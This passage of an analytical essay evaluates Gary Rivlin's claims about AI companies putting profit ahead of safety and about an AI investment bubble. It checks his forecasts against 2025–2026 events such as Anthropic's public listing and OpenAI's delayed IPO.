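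His conclusion holds up best for newcomers. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Both were working on large models before ChatGPT set off the rush for money and staff, so their success is not much help to someone starting now. Inflection started in 2022 and, despite all its money, lasted only two years.

### Safety as "a distant second"

Rivlin thinks the need to earn back all this money has pushed safety aside. In his summary of the book, he writes that safety takes "a distant second" to making money. His first example is DeepMind. When its founders sold the company to Google for $650 million in 2014, they insisted that Google never use their AI for military purposes or state surveillance and that it set up an independent ethics board. By his account, they had turned down a higher offer from Facebook because they didn't trust it with AI. Similarly, OpenAI began as a nonprofit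 in 2015 so that investors could not press it to put profit first. It has since restructured around a for-profit corporation, in which Microsoft holds its 27% stake.

He then writes that at the start of 2025 Google dropped its ban on military and surveillance uses and discontinued the ethics board. He is right about the ban. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. That pledge dated from 2018, when employees protested against a Pentagon contract. It was therefore not the promise Google had made to DeepMind's founders, although both ruled out mostly the same uses.

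Rivlin is wrong about the ethics board, or at least about the date, because Google made no such announcement in 2025. Google never publicly named the members of the board it had promised DeepMind, and it dissolved a separate outside council on AI little more than a week after announcing it in March 2019. This history supports his point better than his version does, because it shows that the promise had come to very little years before ChatGPT started the AI race.

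Rivlin's evidence from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 is mixed. Vice President JD Vance did tell the meeting that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI race. But the declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, not AI safety, as Rivlin says. The British government complained that it did too little to address national security, so the refusal is little evidence that Britain had stopped worrying about the risks.

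The release of ChatGPT is the hardest case to judge. Rivlin says OpenAI rushed it out because it feared that a competitor would get there first. Altman said that OpenAI would not have been a good neighbor if it had built advanced AI in secret. Rivlin partly accepts this. He told Digital Disruption that he had thought the release was a good thing, since the early ChatGPT was too weak to do much harm and started a public discussion while there was still time for one. He is disappointed that the discussion faded after 2023.

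Rivlin told Fresh Air that Google had a comparable chatbot inside the company in about 2020 but was afraid to release it. Microsoft had embarrassed itself in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that was praising Hitler within a day. Google's caution came from fear of bad publicity as much as from principle, but it kept the product off the market until OpenAI, which had less of a reputation to lose, released its own. Google then hurried to follow.

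This makes Rivlin's two main worries hard to reconcile. He wants more companies to be able to compete with the giants, and he wants the race to slow down, but every serious new competitor gives the others another reason to hurry. His answer is regulation that would apply to all of them. He liked President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous behavior and share the results with the government. President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

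## Did he judge the AI boom a bubble, and what has happened since?

Rivlin expects AI prices to fall much as internet shares did in 2000, but he calls this a "correction" and seems to reserve "bubble" for the 1990s. By early December 2026, no fall on that scale had happened. He also expected private investors to bear the losses. That was only partly true when he said it, and it became less true when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

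### What he said in 2025

In his summary of the book, written around its publication in March 2025, Rivlin called AI "both overhyped and underhyped". The only bubble he mentioned there was the dot-com one. In the Fresh Air interview that month, he said it was "not clear how any of these companies are gonna make money", according to Michigan Public's highlights. He was more guarded in San Francisco on April 3. Asked about the next five to ten years, he replied that he was a journalist and not a pundit, Sandbox Labs AI reported.

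El Podcast's *Are We Living in an AI Bubble?*, an undated episode about the book, quotes Rivlin as saying that great things could come from all the money but "a lot of it is going to go up in smoke". The episode notes also mention "inflated valuations, and inevitable failures", but that is the host's summary.

Rivlin gave his fullest answer at a talk in Saratoga Springs, New York, which the Friends of the Saratoga Springs Public Library listed for October 5, 2025. Matthew Lucas, a business professor at Skidmore College, asked him whether AI was in a bubble. Without answering yes or no, Rivlin called it absurd that a few researchers could leave Google or Meta, write a memo and soon have a company worth billions on paper. He then predicted a correction "more or less like" the one that ended the dot-com era.

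"Correction" is a mild word for that. Investors often use it for any fall of 10% or more, whereas the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Rivlin was predicting the end of a bubble, as the term is usually defined.

He gave no date, and he doesn't seem to have returned to the question in 2026. The excerpt published that year came from the book, so it reflects what he thought before March 2025.

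Rivlin did suggest that a copyright ruling could bring prices down. AI companies trained their models on copyrighted work without paying for it (Meta used all ten of his own books). He told the San Francisco audience that this put tens of billions of dollars of investment on "a pretty shaky foundation", because a court might forbid the practice. In Saratoga Springs he still called AI fragile for this reason, though by then he expected the companies to win in court.

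So far the cost has been bearable. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books, less than 2% of what it later raised from its public listing. A ruling that barred any training on copyrighted books would be much more serious.

### Why prices could crash while AI succeeds

Rivlin bases his reasoning on Paul Saffo's maxim that people overestimate the short term and underestimate the long term. The maxim is usually named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, where Saffo worked.

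For the short term, Rivlin gives examples from AI's past. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that computers would pass for people in conversation by 2000, and Rivlin estimates he was off by more than two decades. Researchers in the 1950s predicted that a machine would beat the world's best chess players within ten years, but it took 40. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said that AI would be substantially solved within a generation. For the long term, Rivlin's example is the internet, which eventually became more important than even the optimists of the 1990s had predicted.

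A delay alone can destroy most of a company's current value. Suppose investors expect a startup to be worth $100 billion in three years and want a return of 10% a year. They will pay about $75 billion for it today. If they then learn that it will take 15 years to reach $100 billion, they will pay only about $24 billion. That is a fall of 68%, even though the company will still reach the value they expected.

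Cisco, which made much of the equipment the internet ran on, is a real example. Its shares reached about $80 in March 2000 and did not close above that price until December 2025. Dividends aside, investors who bought at the peak waited 25 years to get their money back, even though they were right about the internet.

This shows that a successful technology can still go through a crash, but not that a crash is coming. A crash would require revenue to arrive more slowly than investors expect, and in 2026 it arrived very fast. That is why Thompson began to doubt that AI was a bubble. He had accepted an account associated with the economist Carlota Perez, in which builders of a major new technology spend too fast and customers' money follows too slowly. AI seemed to him a rare exception because revenue had surged along with the record spending. The payments company Stripe had said that AI companies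 were increasing their revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

Thompson's doubt is reasonable, but a company that spends more than a dollar to earn each dollar of revenue can grow very quickly and still be worth little. Thompson asked Kedrosky to talk him back into his earlier view, and Kedrosky still thought AI was a bubble.

### How his short-term forecasts turned out

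The maxim is weak as a forecast because it doesn't specify when the short term ends. Rivlin gave some dates in his summary. He wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would not be booking flights or handling calendars by the end of the year. He also wrote that AI would not remake the workplace in 12 months or revolutionize the world in two years, but that in 10 or 15 years it would change medicine, education and scientific research.

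Taken literally, what he said about agents was wrong. In January 2025 OpenAI had already released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to fill in forms and make reservations, although it handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could also look at a user's calendar. A determined subscriber could have had an AI book a flight before the end of 2025. But Rivlin was presumably talking about ordinary habits, and there is little sign that many travelers had stopped booking their own flights by then.

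His forecast about the workplace did better, partly because its twelve months ended around March 2026, before most of the growth that Anthropic later reported. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year also grew more than 12-fold, from an implied 1,000 or so in the autumn of 2025 to over 11,900. The same forecast would have been harder to defend over 18 months.

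Heavy spending on AI doesn't prove that AI has transformed work. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains were "debatable and not large".

By October 2025 Rivlin saw some effect on jobs. He told the Saratoga Springs audience that recent graduates were finding it harder to get work, and that he thought AI was largely responsible. He expected a marketing department of 20 people to shrink to 18 or 15 as those who used AI got more done. Cuts of that size would be noticeable but would hardly remake the workplace, so his prediction didn't contradict his earlier forecast.

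Todd's comparison of forecasts with results is a bigger problem for Rivlin. If people usually overestimate technology in the short term, 18 months of AI forecasts should have turned out too optimistic, but Todd found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that figure by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

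Company leaders, whom Rivlin accuses of overhyping AI, came closest, although they were slightly too optimistic. The accusation is still fair for some of their claims, but they were more accurate than the skeptics about test scores and sales. Rivlin's maxim has worked better for everyday life, where people have to change their habits before a technology makes much difference.

He also worried about how OpenAI would make money. In Saratoga Springs he said that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the company still didn't know how to earn a profit from them. He feared that it would let businesses pay to have their products or opinions slipped into ChatGPT's answers. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, but it labels them and says they don't influence the answers.

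### Who would lose the money

Rivlin predicted a correction but saw one big difference from 2000. Hundreds of dot-com companies had sold shares to the public, often on little more than a name and an idea, so ordinary people lost their savings when prices collapsed. OpenAI, then worth $500 billion on paper, was still private. He expected many people to lose money on AI, but said "it's going to be the investors who lose money".

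This was right about OpenAI's own shares, but most of the money tied to AI was already in public companies. According to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026), seven companies closely linked to generative AI made up a third of the value of all listed American companies. Their combined value had risen by $16 trillion in three years, nearly three times the $5.7 trillion that all of America's billion-dollar private startups were worth on paper in late 2026. Not all of that increase depends on AI, since these companies also have large, profitable older businesses. But if the seven lost half their value and every other share held steady, a fund that tracks the whole American market would lose about a sixth.

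Rivlin's "investors" also include people who have never heard of the startups. Venture funds get some of their money from pension funds, as he knows, but pension funds risk more through their shares in big companies. A pension fund with 1% of its money in venture capital and 40% in an index of American shares would lose 1% if every startup failed, but almost 7% if the seven big companies halved in value. The Washington Examiner's *The next bubble to pop* (2026) makes a similar point about the retirement accounts of millions of Americans, but agrees with Rivlin that the technology may prove as important as the internet.

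Private valuations also affect public companies through their reported earnings. When a startup sells shares at a higher price, public companies that own part of it can report the increase in their stake's value as income. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their ordinary business in the first quarter of 2026, much of it paper gains of this kind. That income raised the S&P 500's total earnings by about 12%. If startup valuations fall, these companies will have to report losses under the same accounting rules.

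Borrowing could spread the damage further. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, but a company that can't repay its debts passes the loss on to its lenders, who may then be unable to pay others. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), the business professor Andy Wu says that the companies building data centers are taking on enormous liabilities, though he thinks the largest of them are well insulated. Some of the debt is outside these largest companies. In the month of Rivlin's talk, Meta set up a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data center in Louisiana. Meta kept 20% of the venture, and bond investors supplied most of the money. Rivlin didn't discuss debt when he said who would lose.

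### The public listings of 2026

Leading AI companies moved to go public soon after Rivlin's talk. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported in June 2026 that three very large listings were on the way. SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February, was due to list on June 11. Anthropic had filed the week before, and OpenAI had just filed.

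Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 (Anthropic, 2026). The company and a few existing shareholders sold about $93.5 billion of shares to the public at $83 each. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion at the same price in a private sale. According to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026), the price was above the company's expected range and valued it at $1.5 trillion. That valuation is about 18 times its annualized revenue in October.

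Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares and lose money on them, as people did with dot-com stocks. But the public offering covered only about 6% of the company. If the share price halved, owners would lose about $750 billion on paper, with only about $47 billion of that on shares sold in the offering. Earlier investors, employees and the tech giants would bear most of the rest. So Rivlin's view of who would lose is still partly right for the first months after the listing.

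It will become less accurate as the earlier owners sell. They have sold little so far. Existing shareholders supplied only about 2% of the shares in the offering, so almost all the money went to the company. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell freely. Index funds will also have to buy the shares once the indexes they follow include Anthropic, so many people will become owners without choosing to.

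OpenAI was still private in early December. When it filed for an IPO in June, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has delayed its listing and reduced the amount it plans to raise privately in the meantime. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, so it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

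### Whether the correction has begun

OpenAI's trouble is the closest the leading AI startups have come to a correction, but it is mild, since the new target is still almost 50% above the June valuation. Only weeks earlier, investors were willing to pay more than expected for Anthropic, so they seem to be losing some enthusiasm for OpenAI rather than for AI in general. In 1999 and early 2000, by contrast, Rivlin saw investors buy almost anything with a dot-com name.

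Rivlin had likened 2023 to 1997 and 1998. Internet shares peaked in March 2000, so on the same schedule AI share prices would have peaked between the springs of 2025 and 2026. He never offered the comparison as a timetable, but prices kept rising, which is a reason not to expect AI to follow the 1990s closely.

The delay doesn't prove Rivlin wrong either, though a forecast with no date can be of little use to an investor even if it turns out to be right. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The Nasdaq rose from about 1,300 to above 5,000 over the next three years, then fell to about 1,100. Anyone who sold because of his remark missed the rise that came before the fall. OpenAI's valuation would have to fall 60% from the $1.25 trillion it now seeks just to return to the $500 billion of October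 2025, when Rivlin already expected a correction.

Other observers disagree mainly about demand. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist known for his work at Benchmark, holds a view close to Rivlin's. He thinks that the AI wave is real, that real waves attract speculators, and that a reset is coming.

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, goes much further and argues that demand for AI doesn't justify the spending. He told the Carnegie Endowment in November 2025 that his interest in the subject began with OpenAI's brief firing of Sam Altman two years earlier. In IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he says he isn't convinced that AI is "remotely essential to anyone". That is hard to believe, because thousands of businesses each spend $100,000 or more on Anthropic's products, and they wouldn't if they had no use for them. His doubts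 that those sales can cover the computing costs are harder to dismiss.

Furman has plainly been uneasy about the AI boom. Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits From Bloomberg's Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A* counted 14 variations on the word "worry" in one interview with him. But in November 2026 he estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. American Affairs had credited data centers with about half of the country's economic growth. Furman's figure is much smaller largely because most of the money is spent on imports, which don't count toward American output.

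If Furman is right, an end to the building boom would directly cost the United States less than the size of the spending suggests, because many of the lost orders would have gone to foreign makers of chips and equipment. The stock market is a bigger danger for American households. A crash like the one Rivlin predicts could more than cancel the 0.3% that rising shares have added. People who had counted on their gains would cut their spending, and companies that had borrowed against future AI revenue would still owe the money.
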